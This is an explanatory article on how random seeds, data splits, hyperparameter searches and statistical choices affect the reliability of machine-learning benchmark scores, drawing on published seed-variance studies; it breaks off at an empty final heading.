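# Random seeds, shared hardware and run-time reporting: how far machine-learning benchmark results can be trusted

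## What does "mean ± standard deviation over five seeds" report?

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule. It usually consists of training data, test examples that the model never sees in training, and a metric such as the percentage of correct answers. Researchers train a model with their method, score it on the test examples, and report the score in a table next to those of earlier methods. Most empirical papers in the field base their claims on such tables.

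The score depends on both the method and chance. Training a neural network involves many random choices, which the computer makes with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. Training again with the same seed gives the same result if, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, the rest of the environment also stays the same. With a different seed, the network starts from different weights, sees the data in a different order, and usually ends with a somewhat different score.

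Researchers therefore train the same configuration several times. A configuration is everything they hold fixed: the method, its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), the data and the code. A run is one complete training and evaluation of a model under one configuration and one seed, so "five seeds" means five runs of one configuration. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a method to see what that component contributes. Each ablated version is a separate configuration that needs its own runs, and authors often run it fewer times than the full method.

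*BrainPro* (2025), which presents a model for EEG recordings of brain activity, is typical in reporting the mean ± standard deviation over seeds 0 to 4 for both its main results and its ablations. It attributes the spread to random initialization and training randomness. To use such a figure, a reader still needs to know which random choices the seed controlled and which formula was applied to the five scores.

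### What changes when the seed changes

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the usual sources of randomness in training. The initial weights are drawn at random, for example from a normal distribution centred on zero. The training data are shuffled and processed in small batches. Data augmentation randomly alters each training example, say by cropping or mirroring an image, to add variety to a limited dataset. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting. The results of some GPU routines also vary slightly from one execution to the next, and setting a seed does not remove this variation.

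Reinforcement learning adds more sources of randomness, because the agent gathers its own training data by acting. In the simulated control tasks of *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), the agent starts with random weights and some experience collected through random actions. After that, the environment, the agent's sampling of actions, and the choice of examples for each training step add further randomness.

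The sources of randomness depend on the training recipe. In the language-model training runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), randomness came only from the initial weights and the data order. For the image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026), random noise also entered the training loss at every step. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initialization, data order and augmentation. Varying the order seed while keeping the augmentation seed fixed trains the network on the same altered images in a different order.

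Most papers set a single seed, and what it controls depends on details of the code. The three runs behind each "±" in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, differed in initial weights and dropout. The code did not pass the seed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the training data in the same order. The paper discloses this and presents its standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation. Other researchers fix the order on purpose. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) did so in most of its experiments, partly because it speeds up data loading, and describes the practice as common.

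With a pretrained model, the weights at the start of training may not be random. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four control policies for a low-cost robot arm, two trained from scratch and two pretrained. The seed affects sampling order and noise for all four, but it sets the initial weights only for the two trained from scratch. A wider spread in those two policies' results could therefore arise because the seed changed more things.

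Sometimes the seed controls only decoding, the random choice of words when a finished model writes its answer. The "±" in *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, covers three such seeds. It shows how much accuracy varies when the same model answers again, but not what a newly trained model would score.

The same seed can produce different random conditions in different configurations. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the common habit of setting one global seed for a whole simulation. If two agents have different network architectures, they draw different numbers of random values to initialize their weights, so "seed 0" then gives them different environments. Seeding the agent and environment separately avoids this.

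### Four figures that can follow the "±"

Take n runs with scores x₁ to xₙ. Their mean, x̄, is the sum divided by n. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the standard formulas for the uncertainty around it:

- The sample standard deviation is s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)].
- The standard error of the mean is s / √n.
- The 95% confidence interval, for a small number of roughly normal scores, is x̄ ± t · s / √n. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on n. It is 2.78 for five runs and falls towards 1.96 as runs accumulate.

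The population standard deviation divides by n, while the sample version divides by n − 1. The population version treats the five runs as the whole population. Usually they are a sample of all the runs that different seeds could produce, and dividing by n then gives a figure that is too small on average, because the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Dividing by n − 1 corrects the variance for this.

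Both standard deviations describe how far a single run typically lands from the average. More runs make the sample standard deviation more reliable but do not push it towards zero. The standard error estimates how much the mean would move if someone repeated the whole set of n runs, and it shrinks as n grows. The 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, captures the true mean about 95% of the time.

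An invented example shows how much these figures differ. Five runs score 81.2, 81.9, 82.0, 82.3 and 83.1. Their mean is 82.1, and the squared deviations from it add up to 1.90.

| Figure after "±" | Calculation | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation | √(1.90 / 4) | 0.69 | runs of this configuration |
| Population standard deviation | √(1.90 / 5) | 0.62 | these five runs alone |
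| Standard error | 0.69 / √5 | 0.31 | the mean |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 2.78 × 0.31 | 0.86 | the mean |

An author could print any of these four numbers after "82.1 ±". A rival method with a mean of 82.6 looks clearly ahead of "82.1 ± 0.31" but not of "82.1 ± 0.86", although both describe the same five runs.

Authors may not notice which divisor their software uses. By default, NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, divides by n, while pandas, a library for data tables, and PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, divide by n − 1. The same five scores therefore give 0.62 or 0.69 depending on which function the script calls. With three runs, dividing by n − 1 gives a figure 1.22 times as large as dividing by n. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) considered that gap large enough to state their divisor and the reason for it in *A shape-similarity latent space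 for fluid interfaces*. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* say that anyone with so few measurements that the divisor matters has bigger statistical problems. That seems fair, since a standard deviation from three or five runs is a rough estimate.

Confusing a standard deviation with a standard error is a more serious mistake, and the Edinburgh notes warn that papers are sometimes unclear about which they show. "Standard error" can also refer to the uncertainty in one trained model's score that comes from having a limited number of test examples, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at the charts that AI companies publish and found that the error bars, where there are any, almost always show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Viewers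 tend to assume that such a bar is almost certain to contain the true mean. With many measurements it does so about 68% of the time, and with three measurements only 58%, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, a guide for pharmacologists. For five runs the same calculation gives about 63%.

Readers can't interpret "±" until the author defines it. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asks authors to state whether the error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which sources of variability it captures, and how they calculated it. This request is part of the checklist that every 2026 submission must include. Authors may answer "no" and give a reason, such as the computation that more runs would require, and a "no" alone is generally not grounds for rejection.

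The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, finds it reasonable to check whether a result is stable across seeds, which is roughly what the 2021 checklist asked for in one line. But he sees no use in the checklist's later additions about normal approximations and types of interval, and points out that nobody has shown that they improve papers. He may well be right about much of the list. His objection is weakest against the request to name the quantity, which takes an author three words and shows whether the reader is looking at 0.31 or 0.86.

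### Why a mean and not the best run

A paper that proposes a method makes a claim about how the method will perform when other people use it. One run gives only one of the scores the method can produce, and another run could score higher or lower. Some papers still report single runs in their main tables. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, every cell of the original main results comes from one run with seed 0. The paper discloses this and notes that resuming an interrupted run does not count as another seed. When two of these cells differ by a point, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the method. Averaging over seeds reduces the part due to chance.

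Another habit is to train several models and report the best score. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) criticises this because the expected best score rises with the number of models trained. If a single run has probability F(x) of scoring at most x, then n independent runs all score at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. For normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it.

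If the true mean and standard deviation in the invented example are 82.1 and 0.69, then on average a single run scores 82.1, the best of five scores 82.9 and the best of ten scores 83.2. Two teams using the same method would therefore differ by about a point on average if one reported the best of ten runs and the other reported its only run. Reporting the best run favours teams with more computing power, and papers that do so often omit the number of runs, so readers cannot correct for it.

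Researchers who report a best run may have picked it by its score on separate validation examples rather than by its test score. For normally distributed scores, Bajgar and colleagues showed that the expected gain is then the gain from picking by test score multiplied by the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. A high correlation therefore leaves most of the inflation in place. When the correlation is close to zero, as they found in some of their experiments, reporting the selected run is little different from reporting a single arbitrary run.

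A best score is also hard to contradict, because it means only that a model reached that number once. That can be true no matter how many replications do worse.

Bajgar and colleagues accept one good argument for reporting the best run instead of the mean. A company that deploys a model may train ten and keep the one that does best on validation data, so the mean understates the performance it will get. They propose reporting the expected best of a stated number of runs, estimated from at least that many runs and preferably more. Methods can then be compared if everyone uses the same number. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a similar but simpler approach, reporting both the average and the best of three seeds for every method, though without error bars.

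### Scores and run times

Many papers also report how long training took. Wall-clock time is the real time between the start and end of a job, including any waiting within the job. Authors may summarize several such times by their median, the middle value when the times are sorted, which one very slow job barely changes. The jobs often run on a shared cluster, a group of computers on which a scheduler places many users' jobs. A heterogeneous cluster contains several GPU models, so two runs of the same configuration may run on chips of quite different speeds. The NeurIPS checklist has items on reporting hardware type, execution time and error bars.

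Scores vary mainly because of random choices inside the training program, most of which can be reproduced by fixing the seed. Run times vary largely because of conditions outside the program. Krishnamachari names background processes, competition for the GPU and thermal throttling, in which a chip slows down to avoid overheating. Changing the seed deliberately samples the variation in scores, but it captures variation in run time only incidentally, through the machines the scheduler assigns. A second run with the same seed can produce the same score but take much longer.

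## How much do scores change when only the seed changes?

In the experiments below, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranges from about 0.1 percentage points for a pretrained image classifier to about 11 points for a language model fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. In reinforcement learning, the standard deviation of the score can be around a third of the mean.

### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

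In an early demonstration, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run. They changed only the seed between runs, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

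A two-sample t-test divides the difference between two group means by the standard error of that difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if both groups come from the same distribution. Both groups here did, because they were made by randomly dividing identical runs. If the p-value were right, such a division would produce a gap this large about once in 600 attempts.

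The reported t-value and p-value can't both come from one test on ten scores, though. With five runs in each group, t = −9.09 corresponds to p ≈ 0.00002. The figure's caption describes an average t-test "across entire training distribution". Most likely, Henderson and colleagues ran the test at each point of the learning curves and averaged the t-values and p-values separately. Each of those tests would correctly treat one run as one observation. But all the points come from the same ten runs, so averaging over them adds no independent evidence, and an average of p-values is not a p-value.

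A simple count also suggests that 0.0016 is too small. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so a random division has a 1/126 chance, or about 0.008, of being the most extreme one. Unless we assume that the scores are normally distributed, ten runs split this way cannot give a p-value below that. The published p-value is therefore not valid. The experiment shows that two averages of five runs that differ only in their seeds can lie far apart, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

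Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often a statistical test falsely finds a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first ran the same code for DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, five times as "Algo1" and five times as "Algo2". They compared one score per run with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and got p = 0.031, a false positive. Then they took 42 runs of one DDPG variant, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested each pair. With groups of five, Welch's test falsely found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, close to its intended false-positive rate of 5%.

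A test that counts each run once therefore works roughly as intended, even on scores this noisy. In a first batch of five runs, that DDPG variant averaged 3,523 points on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 1,341.

### Ten thousand seeds on one image benchmark

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per run, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely treat a gap of that size as a significant improvement.

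The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of seeds, as the best score itself does. Among 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.77 points here. Picard's extremes are about that far apart, so chance alone can explain them. Two runs picked at random would differ by only about 0.26 points on average.

Longer training did not reduce the variation between seeds much. With 500 seeds and twice the training time, the standard deviation was 0.20 points, and the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy had levelled off. On ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 0.37 to 0.46 points. All runs of a given network started from the same weights except in the last layer, so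 training from scratch might produce a wider spread.

Picard's larger worry is that researchers collectively search for lucky seeds without meaning to. Major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and each team tries many variants of its model. Even a useless change to the code acts like a new seed, and reviewers favour the highest scores. This is plausible, but his experiment doesn't measure how much this selection affects published results. He also acknowledges that his classifier performed at roughly the 2016 state of the art.

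### Fine-tuned language models

More recent measurements on language models include much larger spreads. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, rating the truth of political statements, and answering yes-or-no questions. Four of the models were older statistical methods such as logistic regression. The other five, including BERT and T5, were small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

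Their main score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of items a model assigns to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of items in that class that the model finds). The statistical methods' scores barely changed between seeds. According to the abstract, the transformers' scores had a standard deviation above 0.075 in nine of 11 combinations of model and task, but the detailed results show only eight above that level, with the ninth at 0.073. The largest standard deviation was 0.21. Papers in this field have presented gains below 0.02 as progress, and one of them put RoBERTa ahead of XLNet by 0.008.

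Yuan and Zobel also used bootstrapping to see how much of the spread between seeds came from the choice of test examples. They repeatedly drew a new test set from the old one, with replacement, and rescored the same model's answers. The standard deviation of F1 was around 0.015 or lower, so the choice of test examples cannot explain most of the spread.

Many of the large standard deviations probably arise because some runs never learned the task while others did. The answer is "yes" for about 59% of the yes-or-no questions. The transformer BART averaged 70% accuracy on them over 100 seeds, but the BART model used for the bootstrap scored 60% with a recall of 0.51, about what a model would get by answering "yes" every time.

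The study used fixed training settings rather than tuning them for each model, so it may overstate how much a carefully tuned model's scores vary between seeds. Yuan and Zobel reply that this objection would hold only if choosing a seed after seeing the results were acceptable. Their reply seems too hasty, because a learning rate that works for nearly every seed is a legitimate improvement to a method, unlike a lucky seed.

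A larger and newer model can also fail this way. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seed set the starting values of these matrices and the order of the training data. Runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7.

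The usual error bar for a test of this size, which covers only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call the training variation roughly twice as large, apparently comparing its full range of 7.7 points with one side of the error bar. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the seed-to-seed standard deviation is about 2.5 times that. With only three runs, the estimate of that standard deviation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even the lower end is above 1.7.

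The low run accounts for nearly all of the spread. It left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its logic score fell to 35.6 from the mid-50s. Other properties hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, at a typical length of 132 to 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences of a few points between single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down after seeing the results from repeated seeds. They kept one accuracy effect of 6.9 points because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

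Smaller tasks show similar spreads without an obvious collapse. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was 4.3 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect (variances of 18.22 and 12.83). No seed did consistently better than the others across tasks.

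### Pretraining and reasoning benchmarks

Pretraining, in which a language model first learns from a huge body of text, is so expensive that authors often run each configuration only once. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, and it still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. But scores were fairly stable on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and so was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

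The same contrast between benchmarks appears at 3 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps to train a model on artificial symbol sequences before real text, with three seeds per approach. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, models trained without the artificial sequences differed by 1.6 points. The estimated effect of the method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a study with one seed could have reported either a small loss or a gain of almost a point. On HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the gains were large and appeared with every seed.

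An average over many tasks varies much less than a score on a single task. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of one pretraining run three times, each time on different data. The averages over ten tasks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Scores on single tasks varied more. On CSQA, a test of common sense, they were 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4. The three models shared 90% of their training, so the experiment probably understates the variation between full runs.

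Scores on reasoning benchmarks can change a lot without any retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models with 20 seeds each, and the seeds affected only the random choice of words in the answers. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The largest were on two mathematics contests, AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. One more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points.

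The upper figure, 15 points, is hard to accept as a standard deviation. If a model's successes on the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The figure may instead be the gap between the best and worst seeds. Even so, a lead of a few points on AIME'24, measured with one seed per model, is very weak evidence that the leading model is better.

This variation nearly disappears if the model always picks its most probable next word. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times this way and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. It warns against using that figure to compare models, because all three runs used the same questions and the choice of questions is the larger source of uncertainty.

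### When runs differ only on the test set

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that for standard image classifiers, nearly all of the spread between seeds comes from which test examples the benchmark happens to contain, and that the models would score almost the same on fresh examples of the same kind. A spread between seeds therefore need not mean that some of the trained models are better than others.

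Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, each for 64 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the test images into two halves to check whether the high-scoring runs were better models, which should do well on both halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

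Scores vary between runs because different runs fail on different borderline images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A run's test score therefore behaves like the total of thousands of separate coin flips, each with its own odds. Some runs get more test images right by chance, but this does not predict how well they will do on new images.

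This gives a way to estimate how much the models really differ. For n test examples, Jordan's estimator is:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test-set error − (1/n²) × sum of the variances on each example]

The first term in the brackets is the observed variance between runs, and the second is the variance that independent flips alone would produce. The remainder comes from runs that do better or worse on many examples at once. For the 64-epoch runs, the standard deviation falls from the observed 0.149 points to 0.033. Standard training on ImageNet gave a similarly small result.

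For tasks with two classes, a single run is enough to estimate the standard deviation of test-set scores across seeds. The method uses an earlier finding that repeated runs are, as a group, well calibrated. This means that if 70% of runs label a set of test examples A and 30% label them B, about 70% of those examples really are A. The average error rate on these examples is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The variance of each right-or-wrong outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, half the error rate. The variance is also half the error rate for any other split, so the test-set standard deviation should be about √(error rate / 2n), where n is the number of test examples. Jordan checked this on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 and found a very close fit.

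The shortcut also applies to Picard's sweep, but only roughly, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and Jordan proved only a lower bound for that case. With an error rate of 9.98% and 10,000 test images, it gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and Picard measured 0.23. He concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but it looks more likely that the high-scoring seeds were mostly lucky on those particular images.

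Someone who wants a good classifier therefore doesn't need to search for a good seed, but seeds still affect comparisons in a benchmark table, because the scores are measured on a finite test set. If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 0.15 points across seeds, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of 0.21 points. For most of CIFAR-10's history, less than one point separated the top two methods. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise, but it cannot correct for a test set that happens to suit one method, because every run is scored on the same images.

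### What makes the spread large or small

Jordan's analysis also gives a quick way to check whether a spread can be harmless. Independent errors produce the most variation when every example is equally hard, so for mean accuracy a on n examples, they cause a standard deviation of at most √[a(1 − a)/n]. A clearly larger spread means some runs really are worse than others. The table applies this check to the accuracy figures above, in percentage points.

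| Experiment | Test examples | Seed-to-seed standard deviation | Most that independent errors allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, 10,000 seeds | 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Yuan and Zobel, T5, yes-or-no questions | 1,635 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.7 (from their ±3.4) |
| Yuan and Zobel, BERT, sentiment | 969 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
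| Yuan and Zobel, BART, yes-or-no questions | 1,635 | 10.9 | 1.1 |

The harmless part of the variation between seeds is larger when the test set is smaller. Cutting a test set from 10,000 examples to 100 multiplies the standard deviation of this part by ten, which is why scores on contests with 30 or 40 problems are so unstable.

Real differences between models appear when training is unfinished or unstable. After only four epochs, Jordan's runs had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on fresh data. Doubling the best learning rate raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance on fresh data grew fivefold. Models also differed more on three variants of ImageNet with images unlike those they had trained on, where the variance was at least six times that on the ordinary validation images.

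Reinforcement learning scores tend to vary widely between seeds because the agent's early luck affects the data it later learns from. The size of the spread depends on the algorithm and the task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, and a single bad move can end an attempt. Henderson and colleagues ran the algorithms TRPO and DDPG five times each on this task. The 95% interval for the mean score was 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO and 607 to 2,370 for DDPG.

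Scores also often vary widely between seeds when models are fine-tuned on little data. COPA has only 400 training examples and RTE about 2,500. But dataset size doesn't fully explain the spread. In Yuan and Zobel's study, the dataset of yes-or-no questions was more than five times the size of the sentiment dataset, yet its spreads were about as large. Jordan compared removing 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with keeping them all and switching off augmentation. Both changes lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%, but the runs without augmentation had more than 3.5 times the variance of the runs with fewer images.

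The choice of model can matter more than either. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 on fresh data. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so using validation data to pick a good run would help with that model. Earlier researchers had reduced this instability by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate.

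When some runs fail outright, a mean and standard deviation describe the results badly. The three Greek models average 73.8 ± 4.4, but two of them scored above 76 and none came within two points of the mean. An experiment with few seeds can also include no failed runs. If one run in ten fails, three seeds will all succeed 73% of the time, and the reported standard deviation will be small.

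## Which sources of variation does repeating over seeds miss?

Repeating a run with new seeds measures only the variation that the seeds control. The choice of training and test examples, the hyperparameters and the computing set-up usually stay the same for every run. If one of them favours a method, it favours all of that method's runs, and the standard deviation across seeds does not reflect the advantage.

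### Data and hyperparameters

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation one at a time on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds and held everything else fixed. To vary the data, they repeatedly drew a training set with replacement from the available examples and tested on examples left out of it.

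Resampling the data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the data order. The two language tasks used a pretrained BERT, so in those tasks the seed determined only the initial weights of the final classifier. Pretraining BERT again with a new seed might have added more variation.

Much of the variation from resampling the data comes from small test sets. If errors on different examples were independent, the limited size of the test set would by itself give accuracy a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points on RTE, which has 277 test examples, and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues observed spreads close to these values when they resampled the data.

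Researchers choose hyperparameters by trying many settings and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, and chance affects which one they keep. Bouthillier and colleagues ran three common search methods 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the differences between the chosen settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights. Researchers who tune a method once and then run it with five seeds don't measure any of this variance.

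### Ten correlated runs can be worth fewer than two

Suppose k runs share one data split and one set of hyperparameters. If another team repeated the experiment with a new split and a new hyperparameter search, all k scores would tend to move up or down together. Let σ² be the total variance of a single run's score, including the variance from these shared choices, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two runs that share them.

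The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by k² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

The first term shrinks as runs accumulate, but the second grows towards ρσ². With ρ = 0.5 and ten runs, the variance of the mean is 0.1σ² + 0.45σ² = 0.55σ². Two independent runs would give 0.5σ², which is slightly less than the variance from ten correlated runs, or even a thousand.

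The usual error bar does not show this problem. With ρ = 0.5, the ten scores share half of their variance and differ only through the other half. Their standard deviation is therefore about 0.71σ, which gives a standard error of 0.22σ. The true uncertainty of the mean is √0.55 × σ, or 0.74σ, more than three times as large.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested how useful such runs are in practice. In their ideal design, every run had its own data split, seeds and hyperparameter search. In the designs that needed less compute, they tuned hyperparameters once, then did up to 100 runs while varying only some of the sources of variation. They repeated each of these designs 20 times to see how much its mean varied.

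| What varied between the runs | Number of ideal runs that the cheap design was worth |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | at most 2 |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Varying everything except the search came closest to the ideal. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal design, and no longer than varying the initial weights alone. But the gain differed greatly between tasks, and in the worst case 100 runs were only about as informative as two runs of the ideal design.

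Better practice can look worse in a table, because authors who include more sources of variation usually report a larger standard deviation, even though their mean is more reliable.

Many benchmarks fix the test set so that scores from different papers are comparable, and varying the data split gives that up. The formula can also overstate the problem when the aim is to compare two methods. If both use the same test set and it happens to be easy, both scores rise and much of the shared error cancels in the difference. Luck in the hyperparameter search does not cancel, because each method has its own search. When a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with a lightly tuned older one, this luck seems a more serious problem than the choice of test set.

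### The probability that A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. They pair runs of the two methods and calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher. This share estimates P(A > B), the probability that A beats B in one run of each, which is 0.5 when the methods are equally good.

They get a confidence interval by redrawing the pairs many times with replacement, recalculating the share each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. They count A as better if the lower end of this interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 0.95 standard deviations. They calculate that 29 runs of each method are enough to detect such a lead with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives.

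They compared this rule with two common habits in simulations based on their five tasks:

| Rule | False positives | Meaningful improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Require the average of 50 runs to lead by a typical published improvement | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B), with 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The second row is a weak test of comparing averages because it requires a lead as large as the typical published improvement, about two standard deviations. The difference between two averages of 50 independent runs has a standard error of only 0.2 standard deviations, so a t-test would require a much smaller lead and miss far fewer improvements. The simulation is therefore a good argument against fixed thresholds but not against comparing averages.

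The 0.75 requirement is also easier to meet than it may seem, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed it. If A wins 33 of 50 pairs, the estimate is 0.66 and the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.79, so the rule accepts A even though the estimate is below 0.75. P(A > B) is still useful to report, because many people who adopt a method will train it only once.

### Three batches of data, eight seeds

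In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) separate the effects of training data and seeds in a language-model agent, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. They trained it to correct three mistakes: continuing after it had placed an order, leaving a required form field empty, and overlooking a filter for remote jobs. For each mistake, they collected three independent batches of training data and trained on each batch with eight seeds. They scored the model by the share of new screenshots on which it took the right action.

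They report the standard deviation from each source. Squaring these gives the following shares of the total variance:

| Mistake | Data batch | Seed | Remaining differences between runs | Choice of test screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Empty field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Overlooked filter (hardest) | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

Scoring the same trained model again added practically no variation. Sahu and Pandey conclude that the training seed is never the main source of variation, but the 10% figure covers only a seed's tendency to do well or badly on all three batches, and there is little reason to expect a seed to be so consistent. If a seed does well on only one batch, that effect is counted among the remaining differences, which they attribute to nondeterminism. With one training run per combination of batch and seed, the seed's effect on a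 single batch can't be separated from nondeterminism.

Running eight seeds on a single batch would therefore show the seed effect and the remaining differences, which together make up about 44% to 60% of the variance. It would miss the effect of the data batch, which was the largest source of variance on the hardest task, although an estimate from three batches is rough.

The measured variation also depends on how researchers vary the data. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs on subsets scored below 0.10, compared with three of ten runs on independent batches.

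Scores on that task also seemed to have two peaks, with about 40% of ten runs scoring near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. A statistical test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that training could not correct this mistake at all. They withdrew that claim after five new runs scored between 0.00 and 0.86.

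### Why the same seed can give a different score

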